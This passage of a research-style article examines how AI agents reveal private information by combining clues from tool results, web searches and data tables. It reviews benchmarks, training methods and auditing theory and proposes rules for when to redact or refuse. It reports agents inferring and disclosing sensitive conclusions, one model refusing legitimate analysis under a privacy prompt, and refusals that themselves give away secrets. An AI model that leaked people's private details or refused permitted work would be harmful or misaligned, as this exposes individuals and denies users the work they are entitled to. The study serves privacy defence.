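All 53 transcripts came from people an agent had already found, so the counts measure how much each treatment helps the people most at risk, not how many interviewees in general would remain exposed. The sample is also small, so a result of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%, and 7 out of 53 with anything from about 5% to 25%. The identities are the researchers' best judgement, since none of the interviewees confirmed them.

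AURA has no formal guarantee, and its protection depends on the attacker. GPT-5.4-mini identified 6 or 7 people from the text of each adaptive version, while Gemini-3-Flash identified between 0 and 3. For the two adaptive versions built on Qwen models, a different model had chosen the categories, so AURA had not been tuned to the three attackers. But each attacker received only the rewritten transcript and a request to identify the speaker, and one that knew how AURA worked might do better. More capable models have since appeared. A transcript that is safe when an organisation publishes it may not stay safe, and nobody can withdraw copies already made.

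AURA can also introduce errors. Human raters found no false statement in 86.9% of its rewritten passages. In one failure, the rewrite turned a speaker close to finishing a doctorate into someone who had recently completed a research project. An analyst of a thousand interviews can probably tolerate such errors, but a caseworker who sends a landlord a letter with one wrong fact may weaken the tenant's case.

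Li and colleagues gave AURA whole interviews, so its agent could see every clue together before choosing what to mask. A filter on the charity's tool results would receive the case notes, the calendar entry and the email one at a time. If AURA's agent had only the calendar entry, it would see a Tuesday rehearsal but could not identify the tenant, so it would have no reason to mask the orchestra.

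## Why steps that are safe alone can be unsafe together

A filter that receives only the charity's calendar entry has no reason to mask the orchestra. A stricter filter might estimate how much each tool result reveals about the tenant and block any that reveal too much, but this can fail no matter how low the developer sets the limit.

Details from several steps or sources can be combined to reveal what none of them reveals alone, which is called aggregation. Lahjouji and Colaco call it "composition" when it takes two or more of an agent's responses and "inference" when one is enough. Other papers call it the mosaic effect.

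### Two bits and a secret

The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits you learn about one by observing the other. It is zero if the two are independent.

Suppose two databases each hold one bit, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the other. The secret is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. If someone reads only one bit, the other is still equally likely to match it or differ from it, so the mutual information between the secret and either bit alone is zero. But someone who reads both bits knows the secret for certain.

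A formula called the chain rule describes what happens when a reader sees result A and then result B, where S is the secret:

I(A, B; S) = I(A; S) + I(B; S | A)

The left side is the information that both results together give about the secret. The first term on the right is what A gives alone, and the last term is what B adds for someone who already knows A. For the two databases, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. A filter that examines each result separately can at best estimate I(A; S) and I(B; S), which are both zero here. All the leakage is in the last term, which depends on what the reader already has. Checking results in pairs would not solve the problem either, because if the secret is the exclusive-or of five such bits, any four of them reveal nothing about the secret.

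Two records can be safe alone but unsafe together when one contains a code and the other explains it. For example, the charity's calendar might list a "type 14" visit for PERSON_1, while a staff handbook defines type 14 as help after a stay in a psychiatric ward. A stranger would learn almost nothing from the calendar entry alone, and nothing about any tenant from the handbook alone. An assistant that opens both learns that the tenant has stayed in a psychiatric ward.

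The nurse example is less extreme, because each detail reveals something by itself. By the earlier estimate, singling out one resident of the city takes about 18.9 bits, and the job, the most revealing of the three details, supplies 11.0. A filter that allowed up to 12 bits per result would pass all three details, although together they supply more than 23. Keeping the total for three results below 18.9 bits would require a limit of about 6 bits per result. That limit would remove the job, and the complaint makes no sense without it. With more results, the limit would have to be even lower.

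Adding up the figures for separate results can also overstate the risk, because details can overlap. If the hospitals recruit abroad, for example, the nurse's job already makes a recent arrival more likely. A result can add more than, less than or the same as it reveals alone, and a filter that has only that result cannot determine which.

### What a limit on each agent guarantees

Some pipelines divide the work among several models, and a developer might limit what each one may reveal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied what such limits guarantee for the system as a whole. In their set-up, the agents work in a line. Each agent holds private information that only it can read, receives a message from the agent before it and passes on a message of its own. The developer limits the mutual information between agent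 i's message and that agent's private information to at most ε_i. Asif and Amiri prove that the mutual information between the final output and everybody's private information is then at most

2^(N−1) ε_1 + 2^(N−2) ε_2 + … + ε_N

for N agents. With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the total comes to 3.1 bits, about six times the sum of the limits.

This result is only an upper bound. It guarantees that the pipeline leaks no more than 3.1 bits, but it does not show that any pipeline leaks that much. Under the paper's assumptions none can, because the steps of the proof also give a smaller bound, the sum of the limits. With the first two agents, the second agent's message reveals at most ε_2 about its own secret. To someone who already knows that secret, the message reveals at most ε_1 about the first agent's secret, because the second agent learned about the first secret only from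 the first agent's message, and processing a message cannot add information to it. The total is at most ε_1 + ε_2, and repeating the argument for each further agent gives 0.5 bits for all five. The published bound for two agents is 2ε_1 + ε_2 because the proof counts the first agent's leak twice.

Asif and Amiri present experiments as evidence that leakage grows with the length of the pipeline. On medical exam questions, with agents built from a 7-billion-parameter model, the average mutual information between an agent's output and its own private information rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. But this quantity is each agent's ε, which the theorem takes as given. The experiments therefore show that individual agents leaked more in longer pipelines, but don't test how their leaks combine. A training method that penalised this leakage cut the two averages to 0.06 and 0.14, and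 reduced the share of correct answers by six percentage points in both cases. The private information in this test was material such as hidden prompts and routing states, so the figures don't measure the risk to people named in documents.

The reassuring sum assumes that the agents' secrets are independent of one another, that each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the message it receives, and that the attacker sees only the final output. All three assumptions would fail if the charity split its assistant into several agents, because the facts in its tools all concern the same tenant, several agents might open the same case notes, and the model company receives every message.

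The two bits show how much the second assumption matters. Suppose the first agent combines its secret bit with a random bit from a shared store, using exclusive-or, and passes on the result. The message looks random to anyone without the random bit, so it meets a limit of zero. The second agent reads the random bit from the same store, recovers the secret and puts it in the final answer. The system has then revealed the whole secret even though each agent stayed within its limit. The same thing can happen by accident when a message contains "type 14" and the next agent can open the staff handbook.

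### Private conclusions from ordinary tool results

These arguments prove that aggregation can defeat separate checks, but they don't measure how readily language models combine the pieces. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies a hostile agent that questions several others, each of which holds part of the answer. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a single agent doing an ordinary task for an honest user, with no attacker.

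An invented expense report illustrates the risk. An employee asks an assistant to prepare the week's expenses, and the assistant checks four sources. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a lunch at the same time. The contacts list describes the other guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid. The assistant concludes that the employee is looking for a job with the competitor and writes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager. A name filter would have removed the recruiter's name but left all the information that supports the conclusion.

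The researchers' test, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 synthetic cases, each of which meets three conditions:

1. The conclusion is sensitive.
2. No single tool result is enough to support it.
3. Some combination of at least two results is enough.

Qiao and colleagues built each case from a private conclusion, which they split into two to five clues. They put each clue in a separate tool result, next to information the task required, and added unneeded tools to bring the total to six. They then wrote a request that did not ask for the conclusion but that an agent could fulfil only by using every result that contained a clue. The agent first chose tools from their descriptions, then received the stored results of those tools and wrote its answer.

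Six models completed an average of 98.0% of the tasks, and 88.6% of their answers stated or clearly implied the private conclusion. This rate varied little between models, from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All six models revealed the conclusion in 730 of the cases, and none did in 20 others.

| Results needed for the conclusion | Tasks completed | Answers that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
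| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

A conclusion that takes five clues is no safer than one that takes two, even though an agent that missed any clue would fail to reach it. The task required all the results that held clues, so an agent that did the task properly had already collected them. An answer that draws on more results also has more places where the conclusion can appear, which may explain why the rate rises, mostly between two results and three.

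Qiao and colleagues checked several features of the test that could have inflated these figures. With GPT-5.4 and one other model, leakage was 85.9% in the ordinary set-up and 85.5% both when they removed the unneeded tools and when the agent opened one tool at a time. Leakage across all six models was 82.3% in the third of cases whose wording was least like the conclusion. People who reviewed a random 30% of the test agreed with the automated judge on 90.3% of its decisions about completion and leakage.

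However, the judge only compared the answer with the private conclusion and did not consider who received the answer, so a remark about somebody's debts counts as a leak even if only that person would read it. The word "sensitive" is also broad, because Qiao and colleagues derived the private conclusions from 65 laws, regulations and policies, which protect many things that few people would worry about.

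One published case shows both the risk and the limits of the test. A support worker asks whether a document marker and an account session belong to the same workflow. One tool result contains a coded marker and another explains the code. The tools had already redacted the person's identity from both. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same two tools and completed the task, but only Qwen3-32B wrote out the marker's meaning. Redacting the identity did not prevent this leak, which came from combining the code with its explanation. However, the secret was only that the person's network records contained a certain kind of addressing data, and the phrase "packet endpoint route marker" in the first result comes close to revealing this by itself. The second condition requires only that a judge consider one result insufficient, which is weaker than requiring zero mutual information.

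The 88.6% rate also doesn't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because every test case contains a conclusion to reveal and every task leads the agent to all the clues. Nobody has measured what share of the charity's sessions have this structure, but if it were 1 in 50 and the rate carried over, the assistant would reveal a private conclusion in fewer than 2% of sessions.

### Reasoning, instructions and further training

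Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them notice that a conclusion is private. When Qiao and colleagues turned reasoning on for four of the models, leakage in the answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. The reasoning text contained the conclusion in 82.4% of runs, and in 440 of 4,000 runs the conclusion appeared there but not in the answer. A charity that logged its assistant's reasoning would keep those conclusions even if the letters it sent left them out.

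The researchers also tried three privacy instructions with the same four models.

| Instruction | Leaked, reasoning off | Leaked, reasoning on | Completed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.4% | 97.9% |
| Report only what the task needs | 87.1% | 69.8% | 94.2% |
| Keep to the recipient, purpose and context | 88.0% | 71.4% | 94.4% |
| Follow privacy law and policy | 86.7% | 73.3% | 99.0% |

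An instruction reduced leakage by at most 3 percentage points without reasoning and by 8 to 12 points with it. Models seem to follow such instructions better when they can first work out what the instruction means for the task. Even with the best combination, about seven in ten answers still revealed the conclusion, and the instruction that reduced leakage the most also reduced the number of completed tasks the most.

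Qiao and colleagues suspect that models reveal these conclusions without being asked because developers train them to give complete and helpful answers. Their method, TOP-Align, therefore trains a model further in two stages. Qwen3-32B first learned from 1,500 example answers that completed a task without revealing the conclusion. It then learned to prefer the better answer in each of 1,800 pairs. The worse answer revealed the conclusion, gave away unnecessary private details, or refused a task that the model could have done safely. Including refusals discourages the model from protecting people by refusing such tasks.

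On 500 new cases, the share of answers that leaked fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after the first stage of training and to 64.8% after the second, while completion dropped from 98.8% to 97.4%. The most effective instruction reduced leakage only to 74.0% on the same cases. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because the new cases were easier to handle safely. The untrained model leaked on 78.4% of them, compared with 88.7% of the original 1,000. The benefit for real tasks could also be quite different, because the new cases were made with the same method as the training cases and only one model was trained, with its reasoning off.

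### What web searches reveal in sequence

In TOP-Bench, anyone who reads the agent's answer sees the private conclusion. In MosaicLeaks, the stress test by Gurung and colleagues described earlier, the observer sees only the agent's web searches.

The test consists of 1,001 chains of questions about three fictional companies. Each chain has two to seven questions, and each answer supplies something that a later question needs. Most chains alternate between private company documents and public web pages. The 15% growth figure in the earlier example links two documents in this way. To make the searches risky, the researchers had a model draft a few web searches for each question that linked one document to the next, and they discarded the question if none of the searches mentioned the linking detail. As with TOP-Bench, the results therefore describe how agents behave on tasks that encourage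 leaks.

Another model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, served as the observer. It read the searches and tried to answer questions about the private documents and to state private facts unprompted. A chain counted as leaking if at least one guess was fully or partly right. Six untrained models leaked on 9.7% to 42.9% of chains. Gemma4-31B, which leaked least, also solved the most chains, so an agent doesn't need to leak to do well.

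Gurung and colleagues then trained the smallest of the six, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. The first rewarded it only for finding the right documents, and the second added a penalty for revealing searches. They tested the original model and both trained versions on 344 chains about a company that had not appeared in training, and repeated the leakage measurement on 100 of those chains with Opus 4.7 as both observer and judge.

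| Version of the model | Chains solved | Chains leaking | Chains leaking, Opus 4.7 on 100 chains | Web searches per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% | 34.0% | 52.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for the task | 59.3% | 51.8% | 75.7% | 7.4 |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 5.1 |

Training for the task alone made the model better at the task but much worse for privacy, partly because it sent nearly twice as many searches. The privacy penalty removed most of the leakage and lowered the share of solved chains by about one percentage point. The penalty also relied on StepFun's judgments, so the trained model might have learned to avoid only the leakage StepFun could detect. The Opus figures help check for this. Opus found about twice as much leakage in the privacy-trained model as StepFun did, but ranked the three versions in the same order.

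The penalty resembles the chain rule. A small classifier estimates the probability that a set of searches gives something away. The training program uses it to estimate how much each new batch of searches reveals alone and how much it adds to what the earlier searches revealed, and the penalty is the larger of the two. When the researchers penalised only what each batch revealed alone, the trained model leaked on 15.1% of chains. When they penalised only what arose from combining batches, it leaked on 14.5%. With both, it leaked on 6.5% and solved almost the same share of chains. Penalising steps separately clearly helped, but it left more than twice as much leakage as using both.

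The privacy-trained model kept its searches specific while leaving out the most revealing items. It named the company in 16.8% of searches, compared with 42.9% for the untrained model, and included a percentage in 5.3%, compared with 17.3%. It was much less successful at hiding the subject of the research. On the 100 chains, Opus guessed the research questions well in 75.7% of cases, but StepFun did so in only 19.0%. The two models agreed less on this measure than on the others, so the true figure is uncertain. This measure may be more important for the charity, because a search provider that sees someone asking about drilling noise and night workers learns the subject of the complaint.

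Telling a model about the risk was less reliable than training it. A privacy instruction lowered the untrained Qwen model's leakage from 34.0% to 25.5% of chains, mainly because the model searched less, and the model also solved fewer chains. The same instruction cut Gemma4-31B's leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% but did not reduce StepFun-3.5-Flash's.

### Filtering names out of each search

Gurung and colleagues also tried two redaction filters, both using spaCy's named-entity recogniser. One removed the company's name and any entity that had already appeared in the private documents the agent had read. The other removed every entity it found in a search.

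| Filter on web searches | Untrained model: solved / leaking | Privacy-trained model: solved / leaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% / 34.0% | 58.1% / 6.5% |
| Entities seen in private documents | 48.8% / 11.6% | 57.5% / 2.0% |
| All entities | 42.5% / 3.8% | 52.6% / 1.1% |

The first redaction filter removed about two-thirds of the untrained model's leakage without making it worse at its task. The second removed almost nine-tenths, but the model solved fewer chains because a search without names, places or dates often cannot find the right page. Neither filter ended the leakage by itself. With the first filter, the model trained only for the task still leaked on 17.1% of chains, compared with 2.0% for the privacy-trained model.

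The less disruptive filter needed a record of what the agent had read in earlier steps to determine which entities to remove from a search, so it was not strictly a per-step filter. Without that record, a filter can only remove everything or select entities by guesswork.

The type of secret also made redaction more effective. Most of the paper's examples of private facts are figures and dates, such as a growth rate or a deadline, and spaCy's recogniser marks these as entities along with names. Removing them leaves an observer little to guess from. The tenant's job and hobby are ordinary words, which such a recogniser would normally leave in the search. The charity can therefore expect less protection from these filters than the table suggests.

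Gurung and colleagues repeated the training with two other small models and again found that training for the task increased leakage and adding the penalty reduced it. One of these models, Gemma-3-4B, leaked on 3.7% of chains after privacy training and on 0.7% without training, but the untrained model hardly ever searched the web and solved only 7.4% of the chains. A low leakage rate is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much work the agent did.

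### What tool operators can learn

Agents contact many outside parties besides search providers. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets separate companies run the tools on their own servers. Each server receives the calls that the agent sends to it, and a gateway that routes all the calls handles the whole sequence. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured what such observers could infer about the person using the agent.

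They created 1,000 synthetic people with 17 attributes each, such as citizenship, religion, name and phone number, and matched the mix of attributes to population statistics. For each person, a model played the user in four tasks, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. An agent carried out the tasks with real tools from 25 servers, making 67,950 calls in total. Another model read the calls, without the conversation, and had to guess all 17 attributes.

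| What the attacker sees | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| The calls to one server | 24.24% |
| All calls in one task | 26.25% |
| All calls in four linked tasks | 32.77% |

For a person with 17 attributes, this means about three correct guesses with no evidence, four and a half from one task, and five and a half from four tasks. The gains are modest, and an attacker cannot easily tell the right guesses from the wrong ones. When Duan and colleagues asked the model to pick out the attributes that the calls actually supported, 45.9% of its picks were correct. Someone using such a profile to search for a person would often rule out the right one because of a wrong attribute.

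The comparison between one server and a whole task is another case of aggregation. The groups behind those two rows differ, but in a matched comparison, seeing every call in a task raised accuracy by 3.09 percentage points over seeing one server's calls, so some clues are evidently spread across servers. Linking tasks adds more clues, because the health and shopping tasks reveal different things about the same person. Longer sequences of calls were also associated with better guesses, although the longer tasks differed in other ways too. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, found that most first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns.

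The text that the agent sent to its tools revealed more about the user than the tools' replies did. An attacker who saw only the tool names, their descriptions and the order of calls guessed 14.53% of attributes correctly, which was worse than guessing with no evidence. Adding the agent's text raised this to 27.71%, while adding the tools' replies instead raised it to 24.54%. Adding both gave 26.25%, slightly less than the agent's text alone, perhaps because replies list many options unrelated to the user. A filter that checks only tool results therefore misses the text that reveals more.

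The attacker almost never recovered exact identifiers. Of its 16,000 guesses at names, phone numbers, email addresses and government numbers, 35 were right, and 34 of those were names. This was partly because the researchers kept personal identifiers out of the users' tasks. The attacker did much better on attributes that a name filter ignores, scoring 57.73% on citizenship and 50.03% on religion, though it would have got some of these right by picking common values. A detector that looked for direct identifiers in these calls would have found very little to remove and left the profile intact.

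Inferred attributes also helped a model guess others. Duan and colleagues gave the model only the attributes it had inferred from the calls and asked it to fill in the rest. It got 21.78% of the remaining attributes right, compared with 18.48% for guessing with no evidence. The starting attributes helped on average even though some were wrong, because attributes such as citizenship, language and religion tend to go together. An observer can therefore learn something about attributes for which the calls contain no evidence.

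Running the attack on all 4,000 tasks with the default model cost about $46, or roughly one cent per task, and a model that cost over twenty times as much guessed correctly only 1.5 percentage points more often. The accuracy may differ for real people. A model playing a user from a written profile may express that profile more plainly than a person would, for example by mentioning a religious diet whenever food comes up, which would make the guesses too easy. But real users often put their own names and addresses in their requests and use the same tools for months, which could make them easier to identify.

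## When to redact, when to refuse

When a tool result or draft answer could help somebody identify the tenant, the charity's pipeline can redact part of the text or refuse to proceed. Redaction lets the task continue, but an agent can still combine the remaining clues. Refusal blocks a clue completely. If the assistant never opens the calendar, nobody learns about the orchestra from it, but the letter to the landlord cannot give the inspection date.

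To refuse, an agent also has to tell risky cases from ordinary work, whereas a filter can remove every name regardless of why anyone wants the text. The obvious place to look for a warning sign is the user's request.

### The same tables under three requests

Ko and colleagues tested how much the request matters with a benchmark called InferLink. Each case gives an agent two small tables. In one example, the first table lists an online shop's customers by number, with their purchases, and the second lists anonymous product reviewers. Each table has 10 rows and nine columns of data, and five of the columns appear in both tables. Three of these shared columns are broad, such as product category, and two are much more distinctive, such as how often the person asks for refunds. Exactly one person is in both tables, and the two distinctive columns reveal the match.

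The researchers built 60 pairs of tables. The shared columns describe personal traits and habits in 20 pairs, places and times in another 20, and a mix of the two in the rest. They made three requests about each pair, for 180 cases in total. For the online shop, the benign request asks whether customers who write reviews also spend more over time. The second request asks the agent to find any customer who appears in both tables, to check that reviewers are real buyers. The third request names one customer, whom the user suspects of boosting the shop's ratings, and asks for that customer's anonymous record. The linkage success rate is the share of cases in which the agent identifies the shared person at any point in the conversation.

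Under the benign request, o4-mini linked the two records in 40% of cases, GPT-5 in 13% and Claude 4.5 in 77%. None of the models refused a benign request. Nobody had asked the models to identify anyone, so a filter for harmful requests would not have flagged these requests.

Even when the request was explicit, the models refused in only 19 of 360 runs. They succeeded in 48% to 92% of cases when asked to find any match, and in 72% to 98% when the request named a customer. GPT-5 refused a quarter of the requests to find a named person by places and times, and Ko and colleagues suspect that these looked more like tracking than the others. The lower success rates for o4-mini came mostly from weak matching, such as choosing the wrong row, rather than caution.

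The benign tasks partly encourage linking records across the two tables. Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that need both tables, and the natural way to relate reviews to spending is to match the rows. But only one person in ten is shared between the tables, so matching rows cannot answer the question, and a careful analyst would compare groups of customers instead. GPT-5 completed 87% of the benign tasks while linking records in only 13% of cases, so the tasks do not require an agent to identify anyone.

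Real tables are longer and messier than these, and many contain no shared person, so 77% does not estimate how often an agent links people in actual office work. The samples are also small. GPT-5's 13% is 8 cases out of 60, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 25%. Newer models have replaced all three.

### An instruction not to link

Ko and colleagues then changed only the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. They added a privacy instruction that forbids the agent to link the named and anonymous datasets through shared attributes. It also requires the agent to refuse requests for a specific person in the anonymous data and to offer totals or general statistics instead.

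| Request | Model | Linked, without → with instruction | Task completed, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 82% → 75% |
| | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 87% → 77% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 97% → 92% |
| Find any match | o4-mini | 48% → 7% | 73% → 63% |
| | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 85% → 79% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 98% → 82% |
| Find a named person | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 77% → 60% |
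| | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 87% → 82% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 99% → 45% |

For benign requests, the instruction nearly eliminated linkage but lowered task success by 5 to 10 percentage points. The tradeoff was better for Claude 4.5, which lost 5 points and linked far fewer people, than for GPT-5, which lost 10 points to remove a risk that was already fairly small.

When a request named a person, GPT-5 usually declined to make the link and completed the rest of the work. Claude 4.5 often declined the legitimate analysis too, so its task success, which measures whether the agent finished the work the scenario called for, fell from 99% to 45%. TOP-Align, the training method described earlier, tries to discourage needless refusals by treating them as bad answers.

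Ko and colleagues' instruction worked much better than the privacy instructions that Qiao and colleagues tried, which lowered leakage by at most 12 points. This is probably because it described the exact operation to avoid and told the agent to expect one identified dataset and one anonymous one. The charity's case notes, calendar and emails are not labeled as identified or anonymous, and the assistant has to combine them to write the letter. Unlike "do not link these two tables", an instruction such as "do not combine details that might identify someone" leaves the agent to decide which details those are.

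### Agents that each hold part of the answer

An agent can also look for warning signs in a series of questions. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tests this with 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold a different table. In one, separate tables link customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and people to insurance claims. Anyone with all three can work out that a man with no diagnosed heart condition has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and is presumably worried about his heart. Other scenarios have the same structure but lead to a harmless conclusion.

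The questioning agent, Qwen3-32B, asks the others for one table at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan, so that a failure would not result from asking in the wrong order. They compared several ways for the answering agents to decide:

- With plain reasoning, an agent thinks step by step and knows only its own table.
- With a list and history, it also has a list of forbidden combinations and the earlier questions.
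- With reasoning about intent, it uses both to work out what the questioner is trying to assemble.
- With repeated voting, one agent votes on each question several times, and a single vote to block is enough.
- With shared-history voting, all the answering agents pool their records of the questioner and then vote, again with a single vote enough to block.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B: blocked / benign success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: blocked / benign success | GPT-5: blocked / benign success |
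|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| List and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Reasoning about intent | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Repeated voting by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Shared-history voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

"Blocked" means that the questioner failed to reach the sensitive conclusion for any reason, including its own mistakes. With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same protection as no defence. Against Qwen3-32B, the questioner reached the sensitive and harmless conclusions at the same rate, 68.9%. The 31.1% "blocked" is therefore just the questioner's failure rate on each task.

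Reasoning about intent stopped most of the harmful questioning but lowered benign success by 12 to 13 points for those two models. Shared-history voting kept benign success at about the same level as plain reasoning. GPT-5 needed these techniques much less. Given the list and the history, it blocked 92.1% of harmful attempts without either one, and the difference between that rate and the rate with shared-history voting could be due to chance.

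Every defence except plain reasoning depends on the list of forbidden combinations, which the researchers supplied. Like the list of quasi-identifiers in k-anonymity, it covers only the combinations somebody thought of beforehand.

### One harmful request in a hundred

The paper's main summary score averages the blocking rate and the benign success rate, as though half the requests were harmful. In an ordinary workplace, nearly all requests are legitimate. Suppose the answering agents receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro still apply.

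| Defence | Average of the two rates | Ordinary requests that fail, of 990 | Harmful requests that succeed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 50.0% | 338 | 6.6 |
| Reasoning about intent | 74.7% | 466 | 0.3 |
| Shared-history voting | 79.8% | 300 | 1.0 |

Reasoning about intent scores far better than plain reasoning on the paper's metric. Among the 1,000 requests, it stops about 6 more harmful ones but causes about 129 more ordinary ones to fail, or roughly 20 failures for each harmful request stopped. It is worth using only if exposing one person is at least 20 times as bad as failing one ordinary user. That is easy to believe if the exposure reveals someone's psychiatric history, but not if it reveals a colleague's travel dates.

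The ratio depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, as might happen with a tool open to strangers, the defence would cause about two ordinary requests to fail for each harmful one it stopped. If only one were harmful, the figure would rise to about 200. A developer who doesn't know this share can't tell from a balanced test whether a defence stops enough harmful requests to justify the failures it causes.

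These counts probably overstate how often ordinary requests would fail. Every benign scenario in the test requires information from several agents, while many real requests need only one table and would arouse less suspicion. Shared-history voting had 38 fewer ordinary failures than plain reasoning, but that gap is four percentage points in a test of 119 scenarios and could easily be chance. It also costs more to run because every agent must vote on each question.

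### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose a volunteer asks the charity's assistant whether a tenant has any health problems. For most tenants, the assistant checks the file and answers no. For the nurse, whose file mentions refrigerated medicine and a monthly clinic, it replies that it cannot discuss the matter. The volunteer can guess from this that the nurse is ill, even though the assistant disclosed no medical details.

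Statisticians met the same problem in databases that answer questions about groups while protecting individuals. *Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) analyses it, and *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, works through two examples. In both examples, a program called an auditor checks each new question against the earlier questions and answers. It denies the question if a true answer would let the user work out one person's value.

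In one example, a database holds a secret number for each of three people. The user asks for the sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest number. If it is 8, the auditor can safely answer, because the user cannot tell whose number it is. Answering would expose somebody only if the largest is 5, since all three numbers must then be 5. The auditor refuses only in that case, so the refusal reveals all three numbers.

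In the other example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop the user from learning any of them to within one point. The user asks for the sum of the first two, and the auditor refuses. Only an extreme sum would pin both numbers down, so the user can infer from the denial that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, and the auditor answers 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. According to Kenthapadi's thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, attackers could use some earlier auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

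The remedy is to make every denial predictable. A simulatable auditor bases its decision only on the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. A program could simulate its decisions without access to the data, hence the name. After answering that the sum is 15, such an auditor would always deny the question about the largest number, because the user cannot yet rule out three fives. The denial reveals nothing new, but the auditor denies the question even when the answer would have been harmless.

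Suppose the charity's funder asks how many of a list of tenants have a long-term illness. If the count were zero, or included everyone on the list, the answer would reveal whether each person has one. Shmatikov points out that any such count is dangerous for some possible set of values. An auditor that ignores the true values and accepts no risk would therefore have to deny every count. Kenthapadi's thesis also describes a probabilistic definition of compromise, which lets an auditor consider how likely a breach is instead of whether one is possible.

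A later paper, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, proposes working out everything each denial reveals and taking it into account when judging later questions. In the second example, an auditor that did this would have worked out what its denial disclosed before answering 50.

A language model that reads a file and then decides whether to refuse is not simulatable, because its decision depends on what the file contains. The charity can come closer by setting the rule in advance. If the assistant declines every health question from a volunteer, about any tenant and without opening the file, its refusal reveals nothing about the nurse. Similarly, if the agent in InferLink's shop example refuses to look for a named customer only when that customer wrote anonymous reviews, its refusal confirms the user's suspicion. InferLink cannot detect this problem, because each of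 its pairs contains a match.

Redaction can leak information in a similar way. If a filter replaces a diagnosis with the label MEDICAL CONDITION, a reader still learns that a condition exists. Using a single label for everything the filter removes reveals less but makes the text harder to use.

### What the model companies forbid

An agent could decide when to redact or refuse based on the model provider's published rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They also forbid classifying people by their personal traits or social behaviour, including by inferring sensitive attributes. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners for uses it considers beneficial.

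According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the latest version of its rules took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic added examples because Claude was doing longer and more independent work, and it drew on new patterns of misuse, including in surveillance. The *Usage Policy* forbids users to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity", or to compile dossiers on them, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. A separate clause covers profiles built from several sources for sale or disclosure to third parties without the person's awareness and agreement. Read literally, the clause applies only when the profile serves another use the policy prohibits.

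Anthropic's surveillance rules also exempt aggregated analysis, journalism, and tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a financial account, as long as the activity does not serve a prohibited purpose. Users are responsible for what their agents do, including through tools and browsers.

Both sets of rules depend on facts that may be missing from the text an agent sees. OpenAI's rule depends on whether the person gave authorisation, and Anthropic's rule on unmasking depends on the user's purpose. In InferLink's example, the shop suspects a customer of faking reviews. Anthropic's rule might or might not allow a request to unmask that customer, depending on what the shop plans to do next. An agent that refused every such request would be stricter than its developer's rules.

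Neither company's rules would protect the nurse from accidental re-identification. The caseworker who asks for a summary has a proper purpose and a right to the file. A job, a hobby or a recent move is not obviously "private or sensitive" on its own, so an agent that applied OpenAI's wording to each detail separately would let all of them through. The companies monitor use and can suspend accounts, which may deter a landlord who wants to unmask tenants, but an honest user can still receive an answer that identifies someone.

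### A rule for choosing

The following order of checks draws on these results. It is a proposal, and none of the studies above tested the whole sequence.

1. **Set fixed refusals in advance.** For each kind of user, the developer lists the kinds of question that the agent never answers. The agent applies the list before it opens a file, so a refusal says nothing about the file's contents.
2. **Redact what the task does not need.** The agent leaves out unnecessary details and makes the necessary ones as vague as the task allows.
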